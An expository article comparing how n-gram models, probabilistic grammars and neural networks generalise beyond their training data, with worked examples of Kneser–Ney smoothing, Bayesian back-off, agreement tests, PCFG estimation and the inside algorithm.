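# Explicit grammars and neural networks: how each generalises beyond its training data

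## Two ways to build a language model, and what happens beyond the training data

A language model takes the words of a text so far and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a good model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". Some language models consist of statements that a person can read, such as counts of word sequences or rules of grammar. Others are neural networks, large arithmetic functions whose numerical settings a training program adjusts until the network predicts the training text well. Engineers also use both approaches to build parsers, which map a sentence to its grammatical structure or its meaning.

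Both approaches date from the mid-twentieth century. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Noam Chomsky's arguments against statistical models and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's arguments against neural models then turned the field towards symbols and rules from about 1965 until the early 1990s. Statistical models came back through speech recognition, where Fred Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term "language model" and developed models based on word counts between 1975 and 1985. The neural language model followed in 2003, and the Transformer, the design behind most current systems, in 2017.

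Scoring the two kinds of model is enough to compare them on text that resembles their training data. Unfamiliar kinds of text also raise the question of whether anyone can predict what the model will do.

### Counts and rules

An n-gram model predicts the next word from only the last n−1 words. When n is 2, the probability of a word w after a word v is C(v w) / C(v), the number of times the pair occurs in the training text divided by the number of times v occurs. Jurafsky and Martin work this out on a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so "am" has probability 2/3 after "I". "Like" never directly follows "I", so it has probability zero there, and so does the whole sentence "I like ham", even though it is grammatical.

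Adding more text does not eliminate zero counts. "Want" follows "i" 827 times in 9,332 sentences from a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. Yet among eight words that Jurafsky and Martin chose because they go together, most of the possible pairs never occur. A usable n-gram model therefore needs a rule for unseen sequences (smoothing or back-off), usually based on a shorter context.

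A context-free grammar consists of rewrite rules with a single symbol on the left. For example, the rule NP → Det Nominal lets a noun phrase consist of a determiner such as "a" and a nominal such as "flight". A parse tree records which rules produced which words. The tree for "a flight", written in brackets, is [NP [Det a] [Nominal [Noun flight]]]. "Context-free" means that the rule applies to NP wherever NP occurs, whether as subject, as object or after a preposition. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) adds a probability to each rule and can then rank the competing trees of an ambiguous sentence. A string that the rules cannot produce still has probability zero. Jurafsky and Martin call this strict division between grammatical and ungrammatical strings a very simplified model of how natural languages work.

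### Fitted weights

A neural network consists of many small computing units, each of which multiplies a list of input numbers by its weights and passes on one number. A neural language model is a network that outputs a probability for each possible next word. During training, a program compares the network's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. It repeats this over billions of words. Current models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of weights.

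The Transformer is a network built around an operation called attention. The word "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" refers to the chicken; change "tired" to "wide" and it refers to the road. A model therefore has to bring information from distant words to bear on the current one. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin give, the new representation of word i is a weighted sum of the representations of the words up to and including it:

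aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers that stands for word j, and αᵢⱼ is larger the more similar words i and j are. Neither the formula nor the rest of the program contains rules about nouns, subjects or phrases. If a Transformer treats "the cake on the table" as a unit, it does so because training happened to produce weights with that effect. Researchers have found traces of parse trees inside trained networks, but only by running experiments.

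A sequence-to-sequence model is a network that takes one string and produces another, symbol by symbol, without an explicit grammar. Translation is a familiar use. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained small models of this kind to turn English sentences into logical formulas. The correct output for "A cat smiled" is cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat and it is the agent of a smiling event. Such a model produces a string for any input, even one that makes no sense.

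### New sentences and new kinds of sentence

Almost every sentence in a test is new, since people keep inventing sentences. Novelty alone is therefore a weak criterion. The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training data, and what matters is whether the test data come from the same one. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, split the distribution into two factors:

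p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is how often each input x occurs, and the second is which output y goes with it. If both stay the same between training and test, the test is within-distribution, no matter how many unfamiliar sentences it contains. If either changes, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD). Usually only the first changes, so the inputs are of a different kind but the correct output for each stays the same. The clearest case is a test on inputs that had zero or negligible probability under the training distribution.

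COGS contains both kinds of test. Kim and Linzen drew 30,000 distinct sentences from one PCFG, trained on 24,000 of them (plus 155 added examples) and kept 3,000 as an ordinary test set. They then generated 21,000 more from separate grammars, each designed to produce something the training set lacked.

Some of those gaps require lexical generalisation, in which a known word appears in a known structure where the model has not met it before. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in the training data only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the model must then interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. Others require structural generalisation, in which a phrase structure appears in a new position or at a new depth. For example, the training data contain "Noah ate the cake on the plate", with the prepositional phrase inside the object, but no sentence with such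 a phrase inside the subject. The model must then interpret "The cake on the table burned".

*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) dismisses the lexical kind as "smart template filling". That is a little harsh, but the two do place different demands on a model, and an average over both can hide a failure on one. Eighteen of the 21 categories in COGS are lexical and only three structural, as *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out. A later benchmark, SLOG, added 17 structural categories to correct the balance. (The vocabulary is not uniform across the field. Hupkes and colleagues use "structural generalisation" for a model's handling of grammatical form, as opposed to its assigning the right meaning.)

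It is often impossible to establish that an input is out of distribution for a large commercial model. Hupkes and colleagues note that developers frequently do not publish the training data, so a supposedly novel construction may have occurred there thousands of times. This is a good reason to take experiments on small models seriously, because the experimenter knows what those models have and have not seen.

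### "Let him easter..."

In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) ask what a language model will predict after the words "Let him easter...", which have a noun where English normally requires a verb. The phrase comes from Gerard Manley Hopkins's poem "The Wreck of the Deutschland", where the line continues "in us". Another of their examples, "The pandemic won't end children can...", is missing a word because of a typing error on the *New York Times* homepage.

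An n-gram model and a hidden Markov model both have definite procedures for this case. The n-gram model backs off to the longest stretch of recent words for which it has reliable counts, which here may be "easter" alone, and predicts whatever usually follows that word. In a corpus of news with capitals removed, that might be "sunday" or "egg". The hidden Markov model assumes an unseen category, such as a part of speech, behind every word. It uses probabilities fixed in training to weigh the chance that a noun really followed "him" against the chance that a verb slot produced an odd word.

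A neural model has no such clause. Bau and Andreas wrote that its behaviour on ordinary text gives little insight into what it will do beyond its training data. They concluded that the "structured, engineered generalization" of the finite-state models had "largely been lost" when the field moved to models with richer features, including neural networks. Their complaint was about engineering, not ability. In the same passage they granted that current models clearly do generalise to new contexts, and they went on to look for regularities in how they do so.

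### Predictable, correct, covered

People discussing this loss tend to conflate predictability, correctness and coverage. A model's behaviour on an input is predictable if someone who knows how the model works can say in advance what it will do. The behaviour is correct if the output is the one people would give. The input is covered if the model gives any output for it.

A general statement such as "this rule applies to every noun phrase" lets us predict how an explicit model will handle a whole class of cases without running it. A trained network is also a fixed function, so anyone can find its answer to a given input by running it, but this tests the network rather than predicting what it will do.

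The n-gram model covers "Let him easter" and its output is predictable, but the prediction, "egg", is probably wrong, because a reader who has taken "easter" as a verb does not expect that word. Grammars can go wrong just as predictably. One of the toy grammars in Jurafsky and Martin has a rule that attaches a prepositional phrase to a verb phrase, but none that attaches one to a noun. For "I prefer a flight from Chicago", it can produce only a tree in which "from Chicago" modifies "prefer a flight", although readers take it to describe the flight.

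A grammar can also fail by producing no parse. If a linguist working from the COGS training sentences wrote a rule that let prepositional phrases modify nouns only in object position, the rule would fit every training sentence, but the grammar could not parse "The cake on the table burned". Kim and Linzen observe that children seem to learn the general rule, NP → NP PP, rather than the object-only version. But a more general rule is not always correct. English allows "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", and a grammar that allowed both patterns for all verbs of giving would wrongly accept the second sentence. An explicit grammar therefore generalises correctly only where its rules have the right scope, whether a linguist wrote them or a program induced them.

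A neural network, by contrast, can give a correct answer that nobody could have counted on. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) reports that almost all the sequence-to-sequence models in its preliminary COGS experiments scored above 99% on ordinary held-out sentences, but between 10% and 70% on out-of-distribution (OOD) sentences. Even ten runs of a single method, which differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), had OOD scores ranging from 54% to 73%. Nobody could have identified the best run in advance from the model's design or its near-perfect score on ordinary sentences. These were small models trained on artificial English, so the results are little guide to how well a current system would do, but they show that models with similarly high scores on familiar input can differ widely on unfamiliar input.

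A system must answer a question to get it right, but across a whole test set it can have high precision and low coverage. A cautious grammar, for example, may answer a third of the questions and get nearly all of those right. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) built on the difference between precision and coverage by combining a high-precision grammar-based parser with a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model.

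*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability by how well people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety, and argues that this often makes more sense than trying to forecast a system's behaviour in full. In its illustration, several systems have the same expected performance of 62.5%, but some are much easier to predict because their failures follow a simpler pattern. A network might be predictable in this looser sense if people know how often it fails and on which kinds of input, even if they can't predict its individual answers.

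### The trade-off as a hypothesis

One claim about the field's history is that it gave up predictability for performance. Bau and Andreas come close to saying this when they write that better prediction came with greater complexity and "a loss of transparency". Writing about parsing, Kim and Linzen said that rule-based systems generalise to new combinations "by design", whereas a standard network can do so only if its training or its inductive bias (its preference among rules that fit the data equally well) happens to produce that behaviour. Shaw and colleagues wrote that sequence-to-sequence models excel at handling the variety of natural language but struggle with new combinations.

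Hupkes and colleagues report that the perplexity of language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English, fell from well above 100 in the mid-1990s to 20.5 in 2020. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is left choosing among, so lower is better. The later model was also trained on vastly more text, so not all of the improvement is due to its architecture.

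It is less clear whether the loss was as large as the claim implies, and the claim is now dated. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks match people in combining familiar parts in new ways, when judged by the same empirical standards. They cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared. That is evidence about correctness and coverage. They are more guarded about predictability, because a misspelling or a change of capitalisation can still change a network's behaviour unexpectedly.

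The hypothesis makes two testable claims. On out-of-distribution (OOD) input, we can predict what an explicit model will do from its rules, but we can find out what a network will do only by testing it. On text that people write, the network covers more and is more often correct. The weakest part of the hypothesis is the assumption that a network has no rules to find because nobody wrote any. A network could follow a regular policy that its makers never stated, and an experimenter could discover that policy and use it to predict further unexpected behaviour. Knowing an explicit model's rules in advance is also of little use if they seldom apply to real sentences or give the wrong result when they do.

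## How a smoothed n-gram model treats a context it has never seen

In an unsmoothed n-gram model, one unseen word sequence is enough to give a whole sentence probability zero. Chen and Goodman (1998) illustrate this in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* with a training text of three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". A bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, scores "John read a book" by multiplying five probabilities: "John" at the start of a sentence (1/3), "read" after "John" (1), "a" after "read" (2/3), "book" after "a" (1/2) and the end of the sentence after "book" (1/2). The product is about 0.06. "Cher read a book" gets zero because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training text.

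Zero probabilities are a serious problem in speech recognition, which was for years the main use of these models. A recogniser chooses the sentence s that maximises p(A | s) · p(s), where A is the sound signal. If the language model sets p(s) to zero, the recogniser can never choose s, however clearly the speaker pronounced it.

The crudest smoothing method adds one to every count. With this 11-word vocabulary, the probability of "Cher read a book" rises from zero to about 0.00003, and that of "John read a book" falls from 0.06 to about 0.0001. But adding one gives the same probability to every unseen pair that starts with the same word. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text, the two are treated as equally likely, although "the" is much more common than "thou". A model can do better by using a shorter context, which here means the frequencies of single words.

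### Three smoothing formulas

In this section, h is the history (the last n−1 words), h′ is the same history without its earliest word, w is a possible next word, and c(·) is a count in the training text. Chen and Goodman (1999) describe the main smoothing methods in nearly this notation in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*.

Jelinek–Mercer interpolation mixes the long and the short context:

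p(w | h) = λₕ · c(h w)/c(h) + (1 − λₕ) · p(w | h′)

The weight λₕ lies between 0 and 1 and is usually higher for histories that occur often. Modellers tune it on text held out from the counts, because on the counted text the best setting is always λₕ = 1, which means no smoothing. The term p(w | h′) is another mixture of the same form, with a still shorter history. The recursion ends at the frequencies of single words, or at a uniform distribution that gives each of the |V| words in the vocabulary probability 1/|V|.

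Katz back-off consults the shorter context only for words that never followed h. Let r be the count c(h w):

p(w | h) = dᵣ · r/c(h), if r > 0

p(w | h) = α(h) · p(w | h′), if r = 0

The discount ratio dᵣ shrinks small counts to free some probability for unseen words. It comes from the Good–Turing estimate, which treats a sequence that occurred r times as if it had occurred r* = (r + 1) · nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ times, where nᵣ is the number of different sequences with exactly r occurrences. dᵣ is roughly r*/r. Katz considered larger counts reliable and suggested leaving those above 5 unchanged. The factor α(h) scales the second line so that the probabilities of all words after h add up to 1.

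Interpolated Kneser–Ney subtracts a fixed amount D, between 0 and 1, from every count above zero:

p(w | h) = max(c(h w) − D, 0)/c(h) + [D · N(h ·)/c(h)] · p(w | h′)

N(h ·) is the number of different words that follow h in the training text. The model subtracts D once for each of those words, so the expression in square brackets equals the share of probability that the subtraction freed.

Now suppose that h never occurred, so that c(h) = 0. The fraction c(h w)/c(h) is then 0/0 and carries no information. In their baseline version of Jelinek–Mercer, Chen and Goodman set λₕ to zero for such histories. In Katz's method α(h) works out to 1, since no word after h has used up any probability. Kneser–Ney needs the same convention as Jelinek–Mercer. All three methods therefore reduce to

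p(w | h) = p(w | h′)

and the model repeats the step until it reaches a history that does occur in the training text.

Suppose a model looks at the three previous words, and "easter" occurs in its training text but never after "him" or "may". The model then makes the same prediction after "let him easter" and "she may easter" as it does after "easter" alone. Anyone with the table of counts can work out the whole distribution in advance, for these contexts and every other unseen one.

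### Counting contexts instead of occurrences

Kneser–Ney differs from the older methods mainly in how it computes the shorter-context probability. Chen and Goodman explain this with the word "Francisco", which may be very common in a corpus and yet occur only after "San". A model that backs off to ordinary word frequencies will then give "Francisco" a high probability after any unfamiliar word. Kneser–Ney instead uses a continuation probability, which depends on how many different words precede w:

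p(w) = N(· w)/N(· ·)

Here N(· w) is the number of different words that occur directly before w, and N(· ·) is the number of different word pairs in the training text.

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 words contains 40,000 different pairs of adjacent words. "Francisco" occurs 100 times, always after "San", and "lamp" occurs 60 times, after 30 different words.

| | "Francisco" | "lamp" |
|---|---|---|
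| Occurrences | 100 | 60 |
| Different preceding words | 1 | 30 |
| Raw probability | 100/100,000 = 0.001 | 60/100,000 = 0.0006 |
| Continuation probability | 1/40,000 = 0.000025 | 30/40,000 = 0.00075 |

If "burnish" is missing from the corpus, a model that falls back on raw word frequencies makes "Francisco" 1.7 times as probable as "lamp" after it, whereas Kneser–Ney makes "lamp" 30 times as probable as "Francisco". Kneser–Ney barely lowers the probability of "Francisco" after "San", because that probability comes almost entirely from the pair count. If "San" occurs 110 times, 100 of them before "Francisco", five different words follow it and the discount D is 0.75, then the pair count gives "Francisco" a probability of (100 − 0.75)/110, or about 0.90, and the continuation term adds less than a millionth.

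Counting contexts may look like a trick, but Chen and Goodman derive it from a reasonable requirement. Averaged over all preceding words, the smoothed bigram model should predict each word exactly as often as the word occurs in the training text. Putting the Kneser–Ney formula into that requirement gives

c(w) = c(w) − D · N(· w) + D · N(· ·) · p(w)

The two c(w) terms cancel, and solving for p(w) yields the continuation probability. Discounting subtracts D from a word's count once for each different word that precedes it, and the shorter-context distribution must restore the same total. For example, discounting subtracts D from the count of "Francisco" once and from the count of "lamp" 30 times.

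The same formulas replace the zero probability of "read" after "Cher". The three training sentences contain 17 different pairs, counting the starts and ends of sentences. Sixteen occur once and one, "read a", occurs twice. A standard estimate of D is n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂), which here is 16/18, or 0.89. "Cher" occurs once, followed by the end of the sentence, so the model passes 0.89 of the probability to the shorter context and keeps the other 0.11 for the end of the sentence. "Read" follows three different words, so its continuation probability is 3/17, and its probability after "Cher" is 0.89 × 3/17, or about 0.16. If "Cher" had never occurred in the training text, the model would pass all of the probability to the shorter context.

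In Chen and Goodman's experiments, a variant of Kneser–Ney smoothing with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more beat every other method they tried. Among the older methods, Jelinek–Mercer did better on small training sets and Katz did better on large ones.

### The assumption behind the rule

Why should the model drop the earliest word, and not some other one? Teh (2006), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney*, gives an answer by showing that Kneser–Ney approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model starts from an explicit assumption about what is likely, called a prior, and revises it in the light of the data. In Teh's model, every history h has its own unknown distribution over next words, Gₕ, with the prior

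Gₕ ~ PY(d, θ, Gₕ′)

PY stands for the Pitman–Yor process, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves distributions. Its mean is Gₕ′, the distribution for the history without its earliest word, and d and θ control how far Gₕ is likely to differ from it. The prior for Gₕ′ has the same form, with a still shorter history, and so on down to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Before any data arrive, then, the best guess about what follows a long history is whatever follows the same history without its earliest word. Teh describes this as a belief that the earliest word matters least.

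Statisticians picture the process as a restaurant. Each history is a restaurant, each occurrence of a word after that history is a customer, and every table serves one word. A new customer either joins an occupied table, with a preference for crowded ones, or opens a new table. To decide which word a new table serves, the model draws a word from the restaurant for h′, which thereby gains a customer too. Let tₕw be the number of tables that serve w and tₕ the number of occupied tables. The prediction is then

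p(w | h) = [c(h w) − d · tₕw]/[θ + c(h)] + [θ + d · tₕ]/[θ + c(h)] · p(w | h′)

This model becomes interpolated Kneser–Ney if θ is zero and each word has at most one table per restaurant. Then tₕ is the number of different words seen after h, and d corresponds to D. The one-table limit also produces the continuation counts, because the 100 occurrences of "Francisco" after "San" add only one to the count of "Francisco" in the shorter context.

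The fuller model also explains why the prediction for an unseen history relies entirely on the shorter context. If θ is above zero and the history h never occurred, the first term is zero and the weight on the shorter context is θ/θ = 1. This weight follows from the prior when there is no evidence to revise it, so the model does not need a separate convention to avoid 0/0.

The discount d expresses a further assumption, that text contains many different words and most of them are rare. Setting d to zero removes this assumption. Teh, in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes*, compared these models on news text, with about 14 million training words and a history of two words. Perplexity was 140.5 for a model with d = 0, 116.7 for interpolated Kneser–Ney and 114.3 for the full Pitman–Yor model, without the two restrictions. Chen and Goodman's variant of Kneser–Ney,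 with three discounts, scored 113.6, slightly better than the full Pitman–Yor model. Teh suspected that this was because the Kneser–Ney discounts had been tuned for prediction, and a version of the Pitman–Yor model with similarly tuned parameters reached 113.2. The theory accounts for the form of the smoothing rule but improved accuracy only slightly.

### A model that keeps the rest of the sentence

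Once back-off has dropped the start of a sentence, the words there can't affect the prediction. A hidden Markov model can keep some information about them in its states, which are the hidden categories behind the words. Bau and Andreas point out that the structure of the whole sentence constrains these states.

Suppose the states are parts of speech. After each word, the model multiplies the probability of each state given the earlier words by the probability that the state produces the observed word. Suppose also that after "let him" the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a verb and 0.01 to a noun, and that "easter" makes up one in 1,000 nouns but, after smoothing, one in 100,000 verbs. The products are 0.0000099 for a verb and 0.00001 for a noun, so the two are almost equally probable, and the model's next prediction is about half what follows verbs and half what follows nouns. If the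 probability of a noun after "let him" had been only 0.001, the probability that "easter" was a verb would now be about 91%.

The hidden Markov model's prediction can differ considerably from the n-gram model's, though anyone can calculate both in advance. The hidden Markov model also has limited memory, because it carries forward only what its states distinguish. A model with one state for all nouns, for example, cannot carry forward whether the subject was singular or plural.

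### Agreement across a relative clause

English often violates the assumption that the earliest word matters least, because a verb agrees with its subject, which may be a long way back. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. One of the models they tested was a 5-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing, trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia.

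Even on pairs as simple as "The author laughs", this model scored only 79%. Some combinations of subject and verb never occurred in the training text, and for those the model fell back on the verb alone and picked its commoner form, whatever the subject. (A recurrent neural network trained on the same text scored 94%.)

The model does worse when a phrase separates the subject from the verb. In "The farmer near the parents smiles", the four words before the verb include "farmer", but the sequence "farmer near the parents" is unlikely to occur in the training text, and back-off drops "farmer" first. This leaves "the parents", which favours "smile". Marvin and Linzen included every combination of singular and plural nouns, so a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun is right only when the two nouns match in number, which is 50% of the time.

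A relative clause can push the subject out of the model's window. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the four words before the last verb are "that the parents love". Changing "farmer" to "farmers" makes "swim" the correct verb, but the model's probabilities for "swims" and "swim" stay the same, so it makes the same choice both times and gets one sentence right and the other wrong. We can work this out from the size of the window without training a model. Marvin and Linzen report that their n-gram model performed largely at chance over the data set.

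The model's successes are just as easy to predict. In the same sentence, it must also assign a higher probability to "the parents love" than to "the parents loves". The subject is right next to its verb, so the model will do this correctly if the training text has enough examples of "parents love".

The scoring rule affects how bad such a failure looks. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts an item as passed only if the model chooses the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, so random guessing passes 25% of items. A model that ignores context and always prefers the same verb form would pass none. The paper gives 50% for such a model, but that can only be the share of its individual verb choices that are correct.

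Average scores on ordinary text mostly hide the problem. Marvin and Linzen note that most sentences are grammatically simple and that local context is enough to predict most words, so a model can have good perplexity even if it cannot take into account a subject far from its verb.

A longer window helps only in limited cases. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, describe infini-gram, a system that handles n-grams of any length over 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its window can include both "farmer" and the verb. But the model can use "farmer" only if the whole stretch from "farmer" to the verb occurs somewhere in the corpus. Otherwise back-off drops "farmer" first, as before.

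### Smoothing as a training penalty for neural networks

Neural networks have no table of counts to smooth. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) looks for a way to apply n-gram smoothing methods to them. It starts from label smoothing, a common technique that penalises a network during training if its predictions stray too far from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The paper proves that training an n-gram model with this penalty gives exactly the same probabilities as adding a constant λ to every count. The constant is λ = γ/(|Σ| + 1), where γ is the strength of the penalty, |Σ| is the size of the vocabulary, and the extra 1 stands for the end-of-string marker. Neural modellers had in effect been using the crudest n-gram smoothing method, so it made sense to ask whether better ones would help more.

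Malagutti and colleagues build the corresponding penalties by comparing the smoothed distribution with the raw one. Strings that gain probability through smoothing supply one term of the penalty, and strings that lose it supply the other. The smoothed distribution equals the raw one plus the gains minus the losses, but the published penalty adds both terms. The general equivalence they state therefore does not follow as written, although the result for label smoothing stands. Their experiments are better read as tests of penalties inspired by smoothing than as tests of smoothing itself.

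The penalties improved a Transformer's average perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 2.4 million training tokens. It fell from 147.12 without a penalty to 137.41 with the Jelinek–Mercer penalty, 142.10 with add-λ and 142.30 with Kneser–Ney. Kneser–Ney helped least of the three, although it is the stronger method for n-gram models. In translation from German to English, the Jelinek–Mercer penalty raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 32.86 to 33.67.

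Lower perplexity on Wikipedia text does not make the network's behaviour on unseen contexts any more predictable. The penalty only influences the weights during training, so the trained network need not output p(w | h′) when h is new. Only experiments can show whether networks behave at all like back-off models.

The tests were also small. The language model had 58 million weights, and the smoothed counts covered only pairs of words. In a preliminary run on a larger translation data set (English to German), the Jelinek–Mercer penalty raised BLEU from 26.75 to 27.35. Add-λ scored 27.07, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Malagutti and colleagues concede that the improvement may not justify the extra computation.

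## How a grammar or a CCG parser treats a sentence it has never seen

A grammar uses categories of phrases to handle a sentence it has never seen, whereas an n-gram model drops words from an unseen context. If the training data contain "the cat on the mat" only as an object, the grammar can still accept it as a subject, provided that it assigns subjects and objects to the same category.

### A grammar from four trees

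Most PCFGs come from a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with parse trees. A treebank of four sentences is small enough to work through by hand: "The cat slept", "The dog slept", "The cat saw the dog" and "The dog saw the cat on the mat". In the last tree, "on the mat" is part of the object and gives the cat's location. None of the four subjects contains a prepositional phrase (PP).

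The probability of a rule is the number of times the trees use it, C(A → α), divided by the number of times its left-hand symbol occurs:

P(A → α) = C(A → α) / C(A)

These probabilities make the training trees as likely as possible, as Johnson (1998) notes in *PCFG Models of Linguistic Tree Representations*. The four trees contain eight noun phrases (NPs). Seven consist of a determiner and a noun, and one, "the cat on the mat", consists of a smaller NP and a prepositional phrase (PP).

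| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP VP | 1 |
| VP → slept | 1/2 |
| VP → V NP | 1/2 |
| NP → Det N | 7/8 |
| NP → NP PP | 1/8 |
| PP → P NP | 1 |
| N → cat | 3/7 |
| N → dog | 3/7 |
| N → mat | 1/7 |
| Det → the, P → on, V → saw | 1 each |

"The cat on the mat slept" has one tree under this grammar: [S [NP [NP the cat] [PP on [NP the mat]]] [VP slept]]. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its rules. "The cat" contributes 7/8 × 3/7 = 3/8, "the mat" contributes 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8, NP → NP PP contributes 1/8 and VP → slept contributes 1/2. The other rules have probability 1, so

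P = 1/8 × 3/8 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 3/1024 ≈ 0.003

An unsmoothed bigram model trained on the same four sentences would assign this sentence zero probability, because "slept" never follows "mat" in them. The PCFG assigns it a nonzero probability without smoothing, because the rule NP → NP PP, learned from the object of the fourth training sentence, also applies to the subject NP in S → NP VP.

### Splitting the noun phrase

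Johnson tested parent annotation, which labels each phrase with its own category and that of the phrase directly above it in the tree. A subject is then labelled NP^S, an object NP^VP, and a noun phrase inside a prepositional phrase NP^PP.

Recounting the rules in the relabelled trees changes their probabilities. All four subjects consist of a determiner and a noun, so NP^S → Det N now has probability 1. One of the two objects contains a PP, so NP^VP → NP^NP PP^NP has probability 1/2. The tree for "The cat on the mat slept" would need the rule NP^S → NP^NP PP^NP, which never occurs in the training trees, so the sentence's probability falls to zero. Yet the split grammar fits the training data better, making the four training trees together about five times as probable as the original grammar does.

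Parent annotation also improves parsing of real text. Johnson estimated grammars from *Wall Street Journal* sentences in the Penn Treebank and tested them on 1,578 other sentences from the same source, using parts of speech in place of words. Annotation increased the number of rules from 14,962 to 22,773. Precision, the share of the parser's phrases that match the annotators' trees, rose from 73.5% to 80.0%. Recall, the share of the annotators' phrases that the parser found, rose from 69.7% to 79.2%.

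Johnson explains part of the effect with a corpus of just two trees. Both have the form "verb, noun phrase, preposition, noun phrase", but in one the PP modifies the noun and in the other the verb. If the PP modifies the noun in 48% of cases, roughly as in the *Wall Street Journal*, the plain grammar predicts only 15%, because its estimate for NP → NP PP is based on all noun phrases, including those inside PPs, which never have a PP of their own in this corpus. The annotated grammar has a separate estimate for objects and predicts 46%.

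The split was harmful in the four-sentence example, but it can prevent mistakes too. Suppose the treebank also contained "The dog saw him". The original grammar would acquire the rule NP → him and accept "Him slept". The split grammar would acquire only NP^VP → him, so it would correctly reject that sentence. In the training data, no subject contains a PP and no subject is "him". A person who knows English can tell that only the first gap is an accident, but the data do not distinguish the two. The original grammar therefore allows both kinds of subject, and the split grammar allows neither.

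Smoothing doesn't get round this. A designer could mix the split rule with the original one, in the manner of Jelinek–Mercer interpolation:

λ · P(NP^S → NP^NP PP^NP) + (1 − λ) · P(NP → NP PP)

With λ = 0.9, the missing rule gets a probability of 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125. "The cat on the mat slept" becomes possible again, but so does the ungrammatical "Him slept".

Johnson describes a general trade-off between bias and variance. Finer categories can describe the data more accurately, but they leave fewer examples for estimating each rule. A grammar would not generalise at all if every tree consisted of S directly above the words, with no phrases in between. It would have one rule for each distinct training sentence and could generate only those sentences.

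Designers do not always foresee what their categories imply. When two PPs modify the same noun, the Penn Treebank normally places them side by side, which gives the rule NP → NP PP PP. Johnson found that this rule had a probability of 0.006 and NP → NP PP had a probability of 0.112. Using the shorter rule twice gives 0.112², or about 0.0125, so the parser always chooses a stacked structure that the annotators did not use for such cases. For the same reason, 1,327 of the 14,962 rules could never appear in a best parse, an unintended result that anyone could have worked out from the rule probabilities.

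### Finding all the parses

A parser must find the trees for a sentence, and there may be a great many. Under the rule NP → NP PP, a noun phrase followed by two prepositional phrases (PPs) has two trees, one followed by four has 14, and one followed by ten has 16,796.

The CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, parses a sentence without listing the possible parses one by one. It fills in a table, called a chart, with a cell for each stretch of the sentence, starting with single words. For each longer stretch, it tries every way of cutting it in two, looks up the symbols already recorded for the two parts, and records any symbol that a rule can build from them. The sentence has a parse if S, the symbol for a sentence, appears in the cell for all the words.

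The inside algorithm works the same way but records probabilities. Eisner (2016), in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*, sets it out for grammars whose rules have either two symbols or one word on the right, as in the example. Let β(A, i, k) be the total probability of all the ways in which symbol A can produce words i+1 to k. For single words,

β(A, k−1, k) = P(A → wₖ)

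and for longer stretches,

β(A, i, k) = Σ P(A → B C) · β(B, i, j) · β(C, j, k)

The sum runs over all rules A → B C and all cutting points j between i and k. Applied to the example, the recursion builds up the same result as before:

| Words | Symbol | Inside probability |
|---|---|---|
| the cat | NP | 7/8 × 3/7 = 3/8 |
| the mat | NP | 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8 |
| on the mat | PP | 1/8 |
| the cat on the mat | NP | 1/8 × 3/8 × 1/8 = 3/512 |
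| slept | VP | 1/2 |
| the cat on the mat slept | S | 3/512 × 1/2 = 3/1024 |

The sum in the inside algorithm matters when a sentence is ambiguous. In "The dog on the cat on the mat slept", either the cat is on the mat, or the dog is both on the cat and on the mat. Each reading has a tree with probability 9/65,536, and the algorithm adds them to get 9/32,768. Replacing the sum with a maximum would find the most probable tree, but here the two trees tie because they use the same rules the same number of times, so the grammar gives no reason to prefer either reading.

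Parsing time grows with the cube of the sentence's length, so a sentence twice as long takes about eight times as long to parse. Listing all the trees would take far longer, because their number grows exponentially.

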